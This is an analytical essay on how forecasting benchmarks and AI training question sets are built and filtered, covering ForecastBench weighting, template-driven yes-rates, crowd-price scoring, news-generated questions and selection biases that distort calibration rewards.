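Paleka and colleagues criticize ForecastBench's question bank for its heavy skew towards Security and Defense, which accounts for 3,353 of the 6,402 questions (52%). But forecasters answer only a round, a sample of the bank that Karger and colleagues draw every two weeks.

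The original paper describes a rule with two steps. Karger and colleagues take an equal number of questions from each source, and then spread each source's questions as evenly as they can across topics. Under the first step alone, each source has a weight of one-ninth. Security and Defense makes up 15.8% of the questions from RFI, 2.4% from Manifold, 15.1% from Metaculus, 1.3% from Polymarket, all of those from ACLED and none from the other four sources. Its expected share of a round is therefore

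(15.8% + 2.4% + 15.1% + 1.3% + 100% + 0% + 0% + 0% + 0%) / 9 ≈ 15%.

The second step would raise this to about 17% if every source had enough questions on each of its topics, but some don't. RFI, for example, had only 19 questions in total.

Later accounts describe a slightly different first step, in which each round has 250 platform questions and 250 template questions. Karger and colleagues give these numbers in slides from April 2025, and Dominus reports the same ones in August 2026. If the sources within each half count equally, Security and Defense makes up 14% to 17% of a round, depending on how evenly the topics are spread. The criticism of the bank therefore doesn't carry over directly to the rounds, though it does apply to a developer who downloads the whole bank and trains on every question once.

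Equal weights for sources create a different skew:

| Topic | Share if each question counts equally | Share if each source counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Security and Defense | 52% | 15% |
| Economics and Business | 14% | 26% |
| Sports | 11% | 11% |
| Politics and Governance | 5% | 6% |
| Environment and Energy | 2% | 12% |

Economics becomes the largest topic because two of the nine sources, FRED and Yahoo! Finance, cover only economics. The rise in Environment and Energy comes almost entirely from the 52 questions about French weather stations. These questions make up less than 1% of the bank but receive one-ninth of the weight because they are the only ones from DBnomics. Few people who started from a list of topics they wanted a model to forecast would give French weather that much weight.

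The weights change again if a developer counts forecasts instead of questions. A platform question requires one forecast, while a template question requires up to eight, for dates from 7 days to 10 years ahead. The 250 platform questions in a round produce 250 forecasts, and the 250 template questions produce up to 2,000. If each forecast became a training example, templates would make up as much as 89% of the reward.

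ForecastBench's leaderboard avoids this by averaging the two kinds separately and giving each average half of the overall score. But Dominus notes that in the superforecasters' results, 57 resolved platform questions count as much as 521 template questions. Each platform question therefore has about nine times the weight of a template question.

Early rounds also included 500 combination questions, each made from a pair of ordinary questions. Forecasters had to give a probability that both events would happen, that only the first would, that only the second would, and that neither would. Exactly one of these four outcomes must occur, so if a developer treated each outcome as a separate yes/no question, the yes-rate would be 25% whatever happened.

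Finally, a reward based on outcomes can use only the forecasts whose dates have passed. For the July 2024 round, five of the eight dates had passed by October 2026. The other three are three, five and ten years after the start. Even fewer dates have passed for newer rounds. Good Judgment makes a related complaint about the leaderboard, where the resolved questions are mostly template questions with short horizons.

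### What a template decides

The choice of template can largely determine how often the answer is Yes, even though nobody then decides whether a particular country or company is interesting enough to ask about. Paleka and colleagues list the templates that ForecastBench used in 2025, including two for ACLED.

The first ACLED template compares the number of events in a country over 30 days with the 30-day average over an earlier 360-day period. Because violence often comes in bursts, the yes-rate can be well below 50%. Suppose a country has 12 battles in 360 days, all within the same 30-day period. The average is one battle per 30 days, and only one of the twelve 30-day periods exceeds it. If the pattern continued, the yes-rate would be about 8%.

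The second requires "more than ten times as many" events as one plus the average. A country that averages 12 protests per 30 days would need more than 130 for a Yes. Adding one to the average can change the answer for every peaceful country in the database. A country that normally has no protests needs at least 11 for a Yes, but would need only one if the formula used the average alone.

The season can have a similar effect. The DBnomics template asks whether the average temperature at a French weather station will be higher on a later date than on the day forecasts are due. One question in the July 2024 round was about Abbeville, where the temperature was about 18°C when Karger and colleagues prepared the questions. One of the later dates was in mid-January, so the answer for that date was almost certain to be No. If forecasts were due in January and the later date was in July, the answer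 would almost always be Yes. A model trained on rounds from the whole year can learn the seasons, but one trained only on summer rounds might learn that temperatures usually fall.

The 52 weather questions also provide much less evidence than 52 independent questions would. If forecasts are due during a heatwave, most of France will probably be cooler a month later, so most of the answers will be No. Training would then reinforce low forecasts on dozens of questions because of one spell of hot weather.

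Topic labels can hide how narrow the templates are. Of the bank's 297 questions under Healthcare and Biology, 215 come from Wikipedia. The only Wikipedia template on health is about whether somebody will have developed a vaccine for a given disease by a given date, so nearly three-quarters of the health questions are probably about new vaccines. Most of these will resolve No over short periods, because vaccines take years to develop. A model could be well calibrated on this topic without being able to forecast a flu season or the result of a drug trial.

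Another Wikipedia template has the opposite tendency. Its questions are about whether a swimmer will still hold a world record on a later date, and the answer is nearly always Yes when that date is a week or a month away. If the two templates were equally common, their combined yes-rate might be close to 50% even though almost every question would be easy.

According to Dominus, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, has announced updated template questions for autumn 2026. New templates could change these yes-rates even if the sources stayed the same.

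### Human choice and automatic choice

Suppose a developer wants a model to forecast protests in every country. On a platform, people are more likely to ask about countries where they expect trouble, and they may know something that isn't in the articles the model reads. A template avoids this kind of selection because it includes every country in the database, whether or not anyone expects trouble there.

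This advantage depends on when the developer makes the list of items. ForecastBench creates its questions before the outcomes exist. A developer who wanted more training data might apply the share-price template to past years, using today's list of publicly traded companies. That list would omit companies that have since gone bankrupt, so the model would learn that share prices rise more often than they do. The developer could avoid this by using the list as it stood on each past date.

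Templates have a more basic limitation because they need data in a regular form. No database contains the data to generate a question about whether two governments will sign a ceasefire by Friday on terms that both have so far rejected. Somebody has to notice the negotiations and write the question. Good Judgment argues that some platform questions resemble its clients' problems because they involve unfamiliar situations and little data. It sells human forecasts of such situations, so it has an interest in stressing their importance. But the coverage condition supports the point, because a reward based only on templates wouldn't depend on the model's forecast of the ceasefire.

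The two kinds of question also overlap. As Good Judgment notes, some platform questions are about the price of a commodity on a certain date or the number of casualties in a war, much like questions from a template. A developer who takes half the questions from platforms and half from templates may therefore end up with more than half of the set about numerical series.

Mixing platform questions with questions from data series can still help a model learn when to give a low probability. In Lu and Zhang's sample of platform questions, 15% resolved Yes. Whether a share price will be higher on a later date is much closer to a coin toss. If a model trained only on the platform questions also forecast 15% for share prices, and half of those questions resolved Yes, its Brier score on them would be 0.3725, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. Training on both kinds of question penalizes that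 mistake and so rewards the model for distinguishing between them.

### Scoring against the crowd's price

Many platform questions take years to resolve. Until they do, ForecastBench, by Karger and colleagues, scores forecasts provisionally, using the crowd's forecast from the previous day in place of the outcome. If the crowd's forecast is m and the model's is p, the score is (p − m)², which is lowest when p equals m, whatever the true probability is. Once a question resolves, ForecastBench uses the actual outcome instead.

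One Metaculus question in the bank is whether the Cavendish, the most common banana in world trade, will account for less than half of banana exports in any year before 2035. In July 2024, the crowd gave this a 48% chance. If the true probability was 20%, a forecaster who said 20% would have received a penalty of 0.28² ≈ 0.078 for the squared distance from the crowd's forecast, while one who repeated the crowd's 48% would have received none. Scored against the eventual outcome, the 20% forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.16, and the crowd's has 0.238.

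If a developer used the provisional scores as a reward, the reward would depend directly on people's beliefs. If the crowd were wrong about bananas, the model would get a higher reward for being wrong in the same way. Choosing topics or templates, by contrast, changes the questions but not the outcomes.

Karger and colleagues defend the method on the grounds that crowd forecasts tend to move towards the truth as the resolution date approaches. The method also keeps slow questions in the set. The human forecasters in July 2024 answered 90 platform questions, and Dominus found that only 57 had resolved by August 2026. Leaving out the other 33 would favor questions that resolve quickly, including those that could resolve early only if the answer was Yes. A developer may therefore have to either accept the crowd's errors or select questions in a way that depends partly on their outcomes.

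Provisional scores also make uncertain questions look easier. A forecaster who matches a price of 48% gets a perfect provisional score of 0, but after the question resolves the same forecast will score about 0.23 or 0.27, depending on the outcome. This matters for a leaderboard that averages resolved and unresolved questions, but less for the training method of Turtel and colleagues, which compares each answer only with other answers to the same question.

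Crowd forecasts can influence a model even when the reward uses only outcomes. Forecasters in ForecastBench may see the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Good Judgment quotes the benchmark's managers as saying that GPT-4.5 gave exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions. The correlation between its forecasts and the prices was 0.994.

Copying the price is sensible when the price is accurate. Dominus compared 527 entrants with the prices they were shown and found that 442 did significantly worse. After a correction for the number of comparisons, none did significantly better. A model trained on outcomes might therefore learn to repeat the price if the developer puts it in the prompt. But on questions where the crowd is wrong, a reward based on outcomes would still favor departing from the price, whereas a reward based on the price would penalize doing so.

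## Generating questions with language models

Forecasting platforms supply questions slowly. Chandak and colleagues collected 20,000 resolved Manifold markets that had attracted enough trading, and these spanned five years. They used a language model to generate another 20,000 questions from the articles of a single magazine, Forbes.

Developers can generate questions backward or forward. In the backward procedure, a model reads an article about a past event and writes a question that someone could have asked beforehand. The article supplies the answer, so training can begin immediately, but the model also has access to the answer when it writes the question. In the forward procedure, a model writes questions whose answers are not yet known, and developers must wait for the outcomes.

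### From 248,321 articles to 52,183 questions

Chandak and colleagues used the backward procedure to build OpenForesight, their training set. They took English-language articles from June 2023 to April 2025 out of Common Crawl News, a free archive of dated news articles. Reuters and the Associated Press don't let Common Crawl copy their articles, so neither agency could be a source. Five outlets supplied the 248,321 articles:

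| Outlet | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Forbes | 110,103 | 44.3% |
| Hindustan Times | 80,000 | 32.2% |
| Irish Times | 29,546 | 11.9% |
| Deutsche Welle | 21,317 | 8.6% |
| CNN | 7,355 | 3.0% |

An American business magazine and an Indian daily together account for three-quarters of the articles. That mix depends on which publishers allow crawling and on which events people think matter.

A language model, DeepSeek-V3, then wrote three questions for each article. In the prompt, Chandak and colleagues ask for answers of at most three words that appear word for word in the article and aren't numbers. The answer must already have happened, and it should reveal the information with "maximal impact". A second model, Llama 4 Maverick, checked the questions, picked the best one from each article and rewrote passages that gave the answer away. The number of questions fell at each step:

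| Step | Questions left | Share removed at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Writing three questions per article | 744,963 | – |
| Checking validity | 295,274 | 60% |
| Picking the best question per article | 157,260 | 47% |
| Removing leaked answers | 150,500 | 4% |
| Filtering by type of answer | 62,279 | 59% |
| Keeping questions that resolve after 1 January 2024 | 52,183 | 16% |

Most questions that failed the validity check failed because the article didn't settle the answer beyond doubt. The check therefore favours events with a clear end, such as an appointment or a tournament final, over slow changes that an article can only describe.

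When several questions from an article were valid, Chandak and colleagues had the second model favour those with clear answers and "high relevance", which its prompt defines by how many people the outcome would affect or interest. This criterion reflects an opinion about which questions matter, but it mostly affects which part of a story becomes a question, rather than which stories do, because the model compares only questions from the same article. It also applied to only 39% of the articles, because the others had one valid question or none.

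The second model picked the first question in the list 44% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Chandak and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek's first attempt was often its best. A bias in the second model toward whichever question came first could also explain the result.

Filtering by answer type removed 59% of the remaining questions, even though the prompt had already ruled out numerical answers. In the final set, about 45% of the answers are people's names and 20% are places.

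Taking one question per article also weights each event by how much the press wrote about it. An election covered in 300 articles can supply up to 300 questions, while a treaty covered in one article can supply only one. Removing duplicate articles doesn't change this, because separate reports on the same election aren't duplicates.

Asking for impact does not keep out sports questions either. Chandak and colleagues applied the same recipe, with a stronger model writing the questions, to 500 random Guardian articles from July 2025 and got 207 questions. Of these, 67 (32%) came from the newspaper's sport and football sections and 20 from its world news section. A match has a named winner and a fixed date, so questions about it easily meet the other requirements.

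Some of the recorded outcomes are announced plans. The articles end in April 2025, but Chandak and colleagues' examples from the set include questions about the host countries of two summits in November 2025 and the month of a Marvel film's release that year. The answers (Brazil, South Africa and July) were correct, but they came from announcements. If Marvel had postponed the film, the set would still reward the answer "July". Chandak and colleagues rejected such questions by hand when they built their much smaller test set, because a venue can change at the last minute.

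*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak et al., 2026) refined the method and applied it to a single outlet, Al Jazeera, which is based in Qatar. Filtering out easy questions left 330, all resolving between January and March 2026. The paper describes their topics as more representative of important events than those of prediction markets. That is plausible when the comparison is with a platform where half the questions are about sports. But because the questions come from only one outlet, they largely reflect one newsroom's judgment of what is important.

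### What the news leaves out

Newspapers report what happens much more often than what doesn't. Paleka and colleagues point out that a newspaper would report schools closing in Nevada but not schools staying open in Washington. A model that turns articles into yes/no questions will therefore tend to write questions whose answer is Yes.

Paleka and colleagues take their examples from a dataset that Dai, Teehan and Ren generated from daily news. One question asks whether somebody will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024, and another asks whether a recall of apple juice will grow to 133,500 cases. Both resolved Yes, although a sensible forecaster would have given each a tiny chance beforehand and nobody would have thought to ask about either. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the dataset consists of such overly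 specific questions, though they call this judgement subjective.

This is an extreme case of outcome-dependent selection. If no body had been found on Omira Street, there would have been no article and no question, so the reward is highest for a forecast near 100%. A model can also use the detail as a shortcut by learning that questions with an exact address or number usually resolve Yes.

For each question, some developers add a slightly altered copy that resolves the other way. Paleka and colleagues consider this a partial fix, because nobody would have asked these questions anyway. Half the questions would then resolve Yes, but people find bodies on a given street far less often than that.

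The answers to OpenForesight's questions are names or places, so there is no yes-rate to distort. But such questions can still assume that something will happen. For example, Chandak and colleagues used the Guardian to generate a question about which country would face a new 25% US tariff in an announcement by 30 July 2025. The answer is India, and the question exists because the announcement was made.

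Suppose that beforehand there was a 50% chance of any such announcement, and a 60% chance that India would be the target if one came. India's overall chance was then 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. In a question set made from news reports, the announcement always comes, so the best confidence for the answer "India" is 60%. That is twice as high as it should be for someone who asks the same question about a coming month without knowing whether there will be an announcement.

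Questions generated from news articles can also leave out companies that have closed. Paleka and colleagues imagine a company that shuts down in early 2025. In 2024, a forecaster could reasonably have been asked about its revenue for the third quarter of 2025, and the correct answer would have been $0. But journalists write little about a company that no longer exists, so a model given news from late 2025 is unlikely to produce that question. If 5 of 100 companies close and the questions cover only the other 95, the reward favours forecasting that no company's revenue will fall to zero.

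Company closures make the news, so questions about whether a named company will shut down may resolve Yes too often. Questions about later revenue, however, leave out companies that have shut down. A model could learn to overestimate the risk of closure in the first kind of question and ignore it in the second, and applying the same shift to all its forecasts would not correct both errors.

News reports can also come late. Chandak and colleagues give the example of scientific breakthroughs, which may be public well before a newspaper covers them. A model could then find the answer in older material and be rewarded as if it had predicted it. To reduce this risk, they show the model only articles from at least a month before the question's resolution date. But when they used a stronger model with web search to check candidate test questions, only about 70% of the resolution dates were within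 a month of the date it found. They skipped such checks for the training questions because of the cost.

### Answering from the wording alone

Paleka and colleagues tested how well a question's wording predicts its answer. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model released in 2021 whose original training data predates the events in question, on earlier questions and tested it on later ones. They gave it the question and any answer options but no news articles. For yes/no questions, they balanced the data so that always giving the same answer would be right half the time.

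| Question set | Options | Accuracy by chance | DeBERTa's accuracy | Share of the gap between chance and 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai, Teehan and Ren | 4 | 25% | up to 80% | 73% |
| The same method with a newer model and better prompts | 4 | 25% | 55% | 40% |
| Manifold | 2 | 50% | 59% | 18% |
| Metaculus | 2 | 50% | 55% | 10% |

(The paper's main text gives the result for Dai, Teehan and Ren as over 80% on yes/no questions. The four-option figure is from the appendix that describes the experiment.)

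The last column makes the results easier to compare, because 55% is far above chance with four options but only slightly above it with two. Better question writing removed nearly half of the advantage over chance, but the rebuilt questions still revealed much more about their answers than questions written by people did.

Paleka and colleagues believe that the classifier relied on easy shortcuts rather than meaningful forecasting. Some of the patterns it learned may have been real, such as that officials rarely resign in any given week. But it could have learned those from the platform questions too, so they don't obviously explain the gap. The difference in format might explain part of it, because only one option in a four-option question comes from the event, and the invented alternatives may look less natural. The test therefore doesn't show how much generated yes/no questions reveal about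 their answers.

A shortcut is a particular problem for a calibration reward because a model that relies on it can look perfectly calibrated. If a model picks the right option 80% of the time from the wording alone and always states 80% confidence, its calibration error is zero. Under the scoring rule that Chandak and colleagues use for named answers, a model with accuracy a and stated confidence q scores 2aq − q² on average, which is 0.64 here. On four-option questions without the shortcut, the same model would be right 25% of the time. If it still stated 80% confidence, it would score −0.24, worse than the 0 it would get for stating 0% confidence.

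*Curating the Future* (2026), a later version of the OpenForesight paper, reports that training on the unfiltered questions made the model worse.

### Writing the questions first

A model that writes a question before the event can't give away the answer. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) describe a system that works this way, built at the forecasting company FutureSearch, in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. They use it to test AI forecasters, but a developer could also train on its questions. The system wrote the questions between 27 September and 2 October 2025, about events up to the end of December. In mid-January 2026, AI agents searched the web to resolve them.

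Each question grew out of a "seed", a piece of text that gives the model a subject. Without seeds, Bosse and colleagues found, models tend to repeat themselves and to suggest topics that are too broad or out of touch with current events. There were 2,500 seeds from three sources:

- 1,800 were recent articles found through GDELT, a project that collects news from around the world. Bosse and colleagues spread these across regions and types of event.
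- 200 were articles from the previous five days, found through a similar project called Media Cloud.
- 500 were explanations of long-term revenue forecasts, one for each company in the S&P 500 index of large US firms. They came from Stockfisher, a tool for choosing shares.

Bosse and colleagues picked these sources because they expected them to lead to valuable questions. They didn't filter the news articles by topic, but they devoted a fifth of the seeds to large American firms by including the company forecasts.

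A model with web access turned the seeds into 14,073 rough questions, an average of between five and six per seed. Another model added definitions, a deadline and a source for resolving it to each question. After further models rated the questions and removed duplicates, 1,499 (10.7%) remained.

Software grouped these into 12 topics, and a language model named them:

| Topic | Share of questions |
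|---|---|
| Regulatory and policy actions | 22.5% |
| US government and public policy | 12.6% |
| Macroeconomics and markets | 11.7% |
| International security and diplomacy | 11.2% |
| Court cases and investigations | 10.0% |
| Gaza war diplomacy | 8.1% |
| Sports and politics forecasts | 6.5% |
| Atlantic hurricanes and extreme weather | 5.6% |
| Iran nuclear program oversight | 4.1% |
| Commercial space launches and regulation | 3.9% |
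| COP30 climate negotiations | 1.9% |
| Elections and vote outcomes | 1.9% |

The topic names are approximate, and the US government group, for example, includes a question about homicides in Guatemala. Still, sport has a much smaller share than on Polymarket, and Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that news seeds favour current affairs over science and technology. The topics also depend on when the system ran. Hurricanes have their own topic because it ran during the Atlantic hurricane season, and a run in February would probably have produced few questions about them.

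None of the 12 topics covers company results, despite the 500 company seeds. The revenue forecasts were for 2030 and 2035, while the questions had to resolve within about three months. Bosse and colleagues also used their prompt to discourage questions about share prices, because a forecaster can get the odds from the options market. The instructions can therefore affect the topics of the questions more than the choice of seeds does.

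### How uncertainty becomes a yes-rate

Of the 1,499 questions, 436 (29.1%) resolved Yes, although Bosse and colleagues had asked for questions closer to even odds. In their prompts, they tell the model to write questions for which a good forecast would be between 5% and 95%, and ideally between 30% and 70%. They also tell it to set any numerical threshold where the outcome is most uncertain.

One likely reason for the low yes-rate is that language models overestimate how much will happen before a deadline. Bosse and colleagues had several AI models forecast the questions, and their average forecasts were between 37% and 42%. If the model that wrote the questions also overestimated, many events it rated as uncertain were unlikely. For example, FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* reports that when a large institution has announced something and the question is whether it will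 happen within three months, the answer is almost always No, because governments and the EU work slowly.

Training on these questions would push a model's forecasts down from about 40% towards 29%. Part of this shift would usefully teach the model that institutions are slow. But the share of questions that resolve Yes also depends on how badly the question writer misjudged the institutions' speed. A question writer with a better sense of timing would have set later deadlines, and more of its questions would have resolved Yes, even though the institutions were no faster.

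Bosse and colleagues point out that a similar share of Metaculus questions, about 30%, resolve yes. The two sets may still not be interchangeable, because quite different mixes of likely and unlikely events can produce the same average.

Aiming for uncertainty also leaves out most rare events, so the reward would hardly depend on how well a model forecasts them.

### How sound the questions are

Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96% of the generated questions are clear enough to resolve. An expert resolved 100 random questions by hand and found three that should be annulled, meaning cancelled without an answer. If every annulment rate is assumed to be equally likely beforehand, the estimated rate is (3 + 1)/(100 + 2) ≈ 3.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%. Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions. The generated questions probably have a lower rate, but the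 interval includes 8%, so they may be no better.

Outside forecasters rated 149 of the questions and accepted about 75%. They rejected more for being trivial or uninteresting (17%) than for being ambiguous or otherwise flawed (8%).

The automated resolver made four mistakes on the expert's 100 questions. It missed two annulments, answered Yes once when the answer was No, and answered No once when it was Yes. These mistakes don't suggest a bias toward Yes or No, but four are too few to rule one out. Bosse and colleagues warn that it is hard to establish that something obscure didn't happen. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five people or organizations linked to Venezuela to a sanctions list. Agents running on Gemini 3 Pro got it wrong, because finding no report of an addition doesn't show that there was none.

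### Running the forward procedure in the past

The forward procedure can be slow, but developers can avoid the wait by applying it to old news. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues generate yes/no questions about later events using only news articles available by a chosen date. A separate model, which can read later articles, determines the outcomes. This gave them 5,120 training questions, with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025, and another 500 for testing. The questions cover politics, economics and corporate decisions over periods from a few days to several weeks.

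Writing questions before their outcomes are known removes much of the bias of back-generated questions. A model can write a question about a company's future revenue while the company is still trading, and the question stays in the set if the company later closes. The set can also include questions about talks that later fail, because the model writes the questions while the talks are under way.

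The separation is only complete if the training data of the model that writes the questions ends before the chosen date. A model trained on news from 2025 might write a question about a politician who was obscure in 2024 because its training data includes reports that he later became prime minister. Giving the model only old articles to read wouldn't prevent this.

Outcomes can also affect which questions remain. Turtel and colleagues discard any question that the resolving model can't settle with high confidence. This can favor questions whose answer is Yes, because an event that happens is usually reported, while the absence of an event may not be. Suppose that 30 of 100 questions have the answer Yes, and that the model can settle 95% of those but only 70% of the rest. On average, 28.5 Yes questions and 49 No questions remain, so the share of Yes answers rises from 30% to 37%. Turtel and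 colleagues acknowledge that their automated steps may introduce biases or gaps in coverage, but they don't measure them.

### What automation changes

Automation largely solves the scarcity of questions. Chandak and colleagues spent about $2,200 generating OpenForesight, or roughly four cents per question. Automation also removes personal questions, such as whether a Manifold user lifted weights today, because newspapers don't report such things. And the questions needn't be repetitive. When Bosse and colleagues had a language model compare 180 pairs of questions, each pair from the same topic, it rated 70% as completely different and found no duplicates.

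But editors still choose which events to cover, and a question set built from articles reflects those choices, including how many articles each story gets. It leaves out the choices of editors whose publishers block crawlers. The forward procedure depends on editors' choices too, because most of its seeds are also news articles.

The developer's instructions also influence the questions, and do so more uniformly. Thousands of people write questions on a platform, and some of their differing preferences cancel out. In a generated set, one sentence in a prompt affects every question in the same direction. The request for answers of three words or fewer shaped all 744,963 questions that DeepSeek wrote, and the request for uncertain outcomes shaped all 14,073 of FutureSearch's. If a developer thinks elections matter more than epidemics and writes this into the prompt, the whole set will favor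 elections.

On the other hand, a prompt is easier to inspect than the motives of a platform's users. Chandak and colleagues and Bosse and colleagues both publish their prompts, so outsiders can read and criticize the instructions. Outsiders can also rerun the procedure with one thing changed, whereas nobody can rerun Metaculus with different users. For example, they could apply the OpenForesight procedure to five other outlets and compare the topics and answers in the two sets to see how much depends on the choice of newspapers.

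## Filtering the questions before training

Most of the questions that developers collect never reach training. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, started with 13,671 Polymarket events and kept 1,338 for training:

| Requirement | Events left | Share removed at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Opened and closed between June 2025 and February 2026 | 13,671 | – |
| Open for at least eight days | 9,051 | 34% |
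| Traded on most days | 1,965 | 78% |
| Price neither almost certain nor directionless | 1,777 | 10% |
| Enough news evidence and no leaked outcome | 1,338 | 25% |

In *AlphaBet*, Ye and colleagues trained a model with a Brier reward on 1,028 events from this set, so these filters affected the model's calibration reward.

Developers have good reasons to filter questions. A question with vague criteria rewards a model for guessing how somebody will interpret them. Questions can also be defective. *LongZero* (2026), which is about reasoning over long documents rather than forecasting, reports that this was often true of questions a model always got wrong, for example because two documents gave conflicting values. Training sets are also small, so a bad question takes a place that a good one could have had. An unfiltered set isn't neutral either. Polymarket keeps reopening very short cryptocurrency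 markets, and without a filter, their weight in the reward would depend on how often the platform opens them. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) filters these markets out of its main pool.

A filter does not harm calibration if it uses only information the forecaster also has and keeps some questions of every kind found in the target population. Many common filters violate one of these conditions.

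### Keeping only resolved questions

Suppose that at the start of 2025 somebody writes 100 questions of the form "Will X happen before 2030?" The events are unrelated, and each has a 10% chance of happening in any year if it hasn't happened yet. Each event then has a 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41% chance of happening within the five years.

After one year, about ten of the events have happened and their questions have resolved Yes. The other 90 are still open, because none can resolve No before 2030. If a developer collects the resolved questions, every answer is Yes, and a forecast of 100% earns the highest reward. Waiting another year or two doesn't help, because the questions resolved by then, about 19 by the start of 2027 and 27 by the start of 2028, are also all Yes. The remaining 59 resolve No only in 2030, when the yes-rate drops from 100% to 41%.

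Some questions are trivial to forecast for anyone who knows that they resolved by a certain date. Paleka and colleagues found that these made up at least 3.8% of a benchmark by Danny Halawi and colleagues, who had selected questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. In another set, by Zhengwei Tao and colleagues, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for anyone who knew that they had resolved by August 2024. If all such questions resolved Yes and 30% of the others did, the yes-rate would rise to 33% in the first set and 37% in the second. The real shift is probably smaller, since some questions can resolve early only as No. Even then, a model can learn to guess the answer from a distant deadline.

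Developers can remove this bias by keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the evaluation date. In the example, that rule would exclude all 100 questions until 2030. Few developers can wait that long, because they also need questions about events from after the model's training data ends.

The cure therefore favours short questions. The events in *Forecast-Dojo* had to open and close within nine months for training, or within three months for evaluation. If new questions open at a steady rate, the share of those opened in each window that also close in it depends on how long they run:

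| Time from opening to close | Nine-month window | Three-month window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 89% | 67% |
| 3 months | 67% | 0% |
| 6 months | 33% | 0% |
| 9 months or more | 0% | 0% |

The training events have four forecast dates on average. Under the rule Ye, Wang and colleagues used to choose the dates, an event with four dates was open for about two to three weeks.

Paleka and colleagues warn that the available window is shrinking because companies now release models sooner after their training data ends. They add that a model that forecasts well over short periods may not do so over longer ones. An event with a 10% chance each year has a 0.9% chance in a given month and a 41% chance over five years. A reward computed only on one-month questions would not penalize a model that answers 1% for both periods.

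The choice of forecast date can bring the original problem back. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian et al., 2026) trained a model on 2,113 Polymarket questions and set each forecast date 7 to 90 days before resolution. If resolution means the day the market settled, the dates can reveal the answer. A question with a forecast date of 1 March and a deadline of 31 December can be in the set only if it settled by the end of May, which for most questions with a deadline means that the event happened. Counting back from the scheduled deadline instead would remove this clue.

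### Popularity

Many developers treat a question's trading volume or number of forecasters as a sign of quality. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting errors, included only Metaculus questions with at least 20 forecasters. Afifi and colleagues required at least $5,000 of trading.

On Manifold, requiring at least 12 forecasters would have removed more than half of the questions that resolved in late 2024. This filter removes many personal questions, but Paleka and colleagues found that it also removes many reasonable ones that attracted too few forecasters, especially those that resolve quickly. A question that gains one forecaster a day takes 12 days to qualify, however good it is. The fix for early resolution removes long questions, so a developer who applies both filters is left mostly with questions that run for a few weeks or months.

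Popularity can also depend on the outcome. Imagine 100 questions about whether a particular minister will resign this year. After the questions open, ten of the ministers become involved in scandals, and five of those ten resign. Traders bet heavily on the questions about those ten and ignore the other 90. If the developer keeps only heavily traded questions, the yes-rate is 50%, although only 5% of the 100 ministers resigned. A model that forecasts from the news at the start of the year cannot know which ministers will have a scandal, so it earns the highest reward by forecasting 50% for each of the ten. Counting only the trades made before the forecast date would prevent this.

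The filter in *Forecast-Dojo* depends more directly on the outcome. It keeps an event with several options only if the option that eventually won had at least 5 trades and 50 shares traded on at least 70% of days. An election can therefore be dropped if an outsider wins after weeks in which almost nobody traded on him, whereas the same election would be kept if a heavily traded favourite won. The filter thus tends to remove upsets, so the reward favours overconfidence in favourites. Five trades is a low threshold, though, so this may affect few events.

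Thresholds can also make a later calibration check less informative. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) requires at least 5 entries in a question's price history for training but at least 100 for testing, partly to limit the size of the test set. A good test score is then weak evidence that the model handles obscure questions well.

### Clarity and evidence

Bosse and colleagues had AI agents grade each generated question on its quality, its lack of ambiguity and how easily another agent could resolve it, and kept only those with the top grade on all three. Such strict grading favours events that leave an official record. Questions about a court ruling or a published inflation figure pass easily. It is harder to settle whether a ceasefire is holding or a militia is gaining support in a province, even though a government may care more about the answer.

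Questions about prominent events are also easier to resolve. If the United States attacked Greenland, everybody would hear about it, so the absence of reports is good evidence for a No. Bosse and colleagues contrast this with a question about whether the EU or Italy would finance an East African extension of the Blue-Raman undersea cable. If neither did, hardly anyone would report it. Filtering for resolvability will therefore tend to remove questions about obscure events, and may do so more often when the event didn't happen.

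Official data can be missing at unusual times. In Bosse and colleagues' sample of 100 questions, an expert annulled three, including one that had no answer because a US government shutdown had stopped data collection. A developer who drops such questions removes the months in which governments stop publishing figures, and those months may also be unusual for the economy.

Han and colleagues added a test of whether each question is safe for public release. Without searching the web, a language model removes any question it labels sensitive, harmful or inappropriate. If it labels questions about terrorist attacks as sensitive, the reward will not depend on whether the trained model can forecast such attacks.

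The last filter in *Forecast-Dojo* kept an event only if a language model judged the news coverage sufficient for an informed forecast. Another model wrote search queries for each event, and the judging model read the 15 best-matching articles dated no later than two days before the close. All the articles were in English, so an event covered only in the Indonesian press would probably fail. A model trained on the remaining events gets little practice with thinly reported ones, where the best forecast is often close to the base rate.

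Ye, Wang and colleagues tried to keep outcomes from influencing this step. The model that judged the articles had training data ending in May 2025, before any of the events opened. But the model that wrote the queries had training data running to January 2026, which may have included the outcomes of many of the training events. Its instructions were not to search for the outcome, which reduces the risk that this data influenced the queries but doesn't rule it out.

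### Difficulty

Developers often remove questions that are too easy or too hard. *LongZero* does this because its training algorithm, GRPO, compares several answers to the same question. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the comparison. *LongZero* therefore keeps a question only if the model answers it correctly on some attempts but not others.

This reason is weaker for forecasting, because forecasts of 20% and 40% earn different Brier rewards even though both count as No. Copying the rule could also badly skew the training questions. Consider 100 events that each have a 5% chance, and a model that always forecasts less than 50%. On average, the model counts as right every time on the 95 events that don't happen and wrong every time on the five that do. The full rule removes all 100 questions, so the model gets no training on rare events. Removing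 only the 95 easy questions leaves five that all resolve Yes, while removing only the five failures as probably defective leaves 95 that all resolve No.

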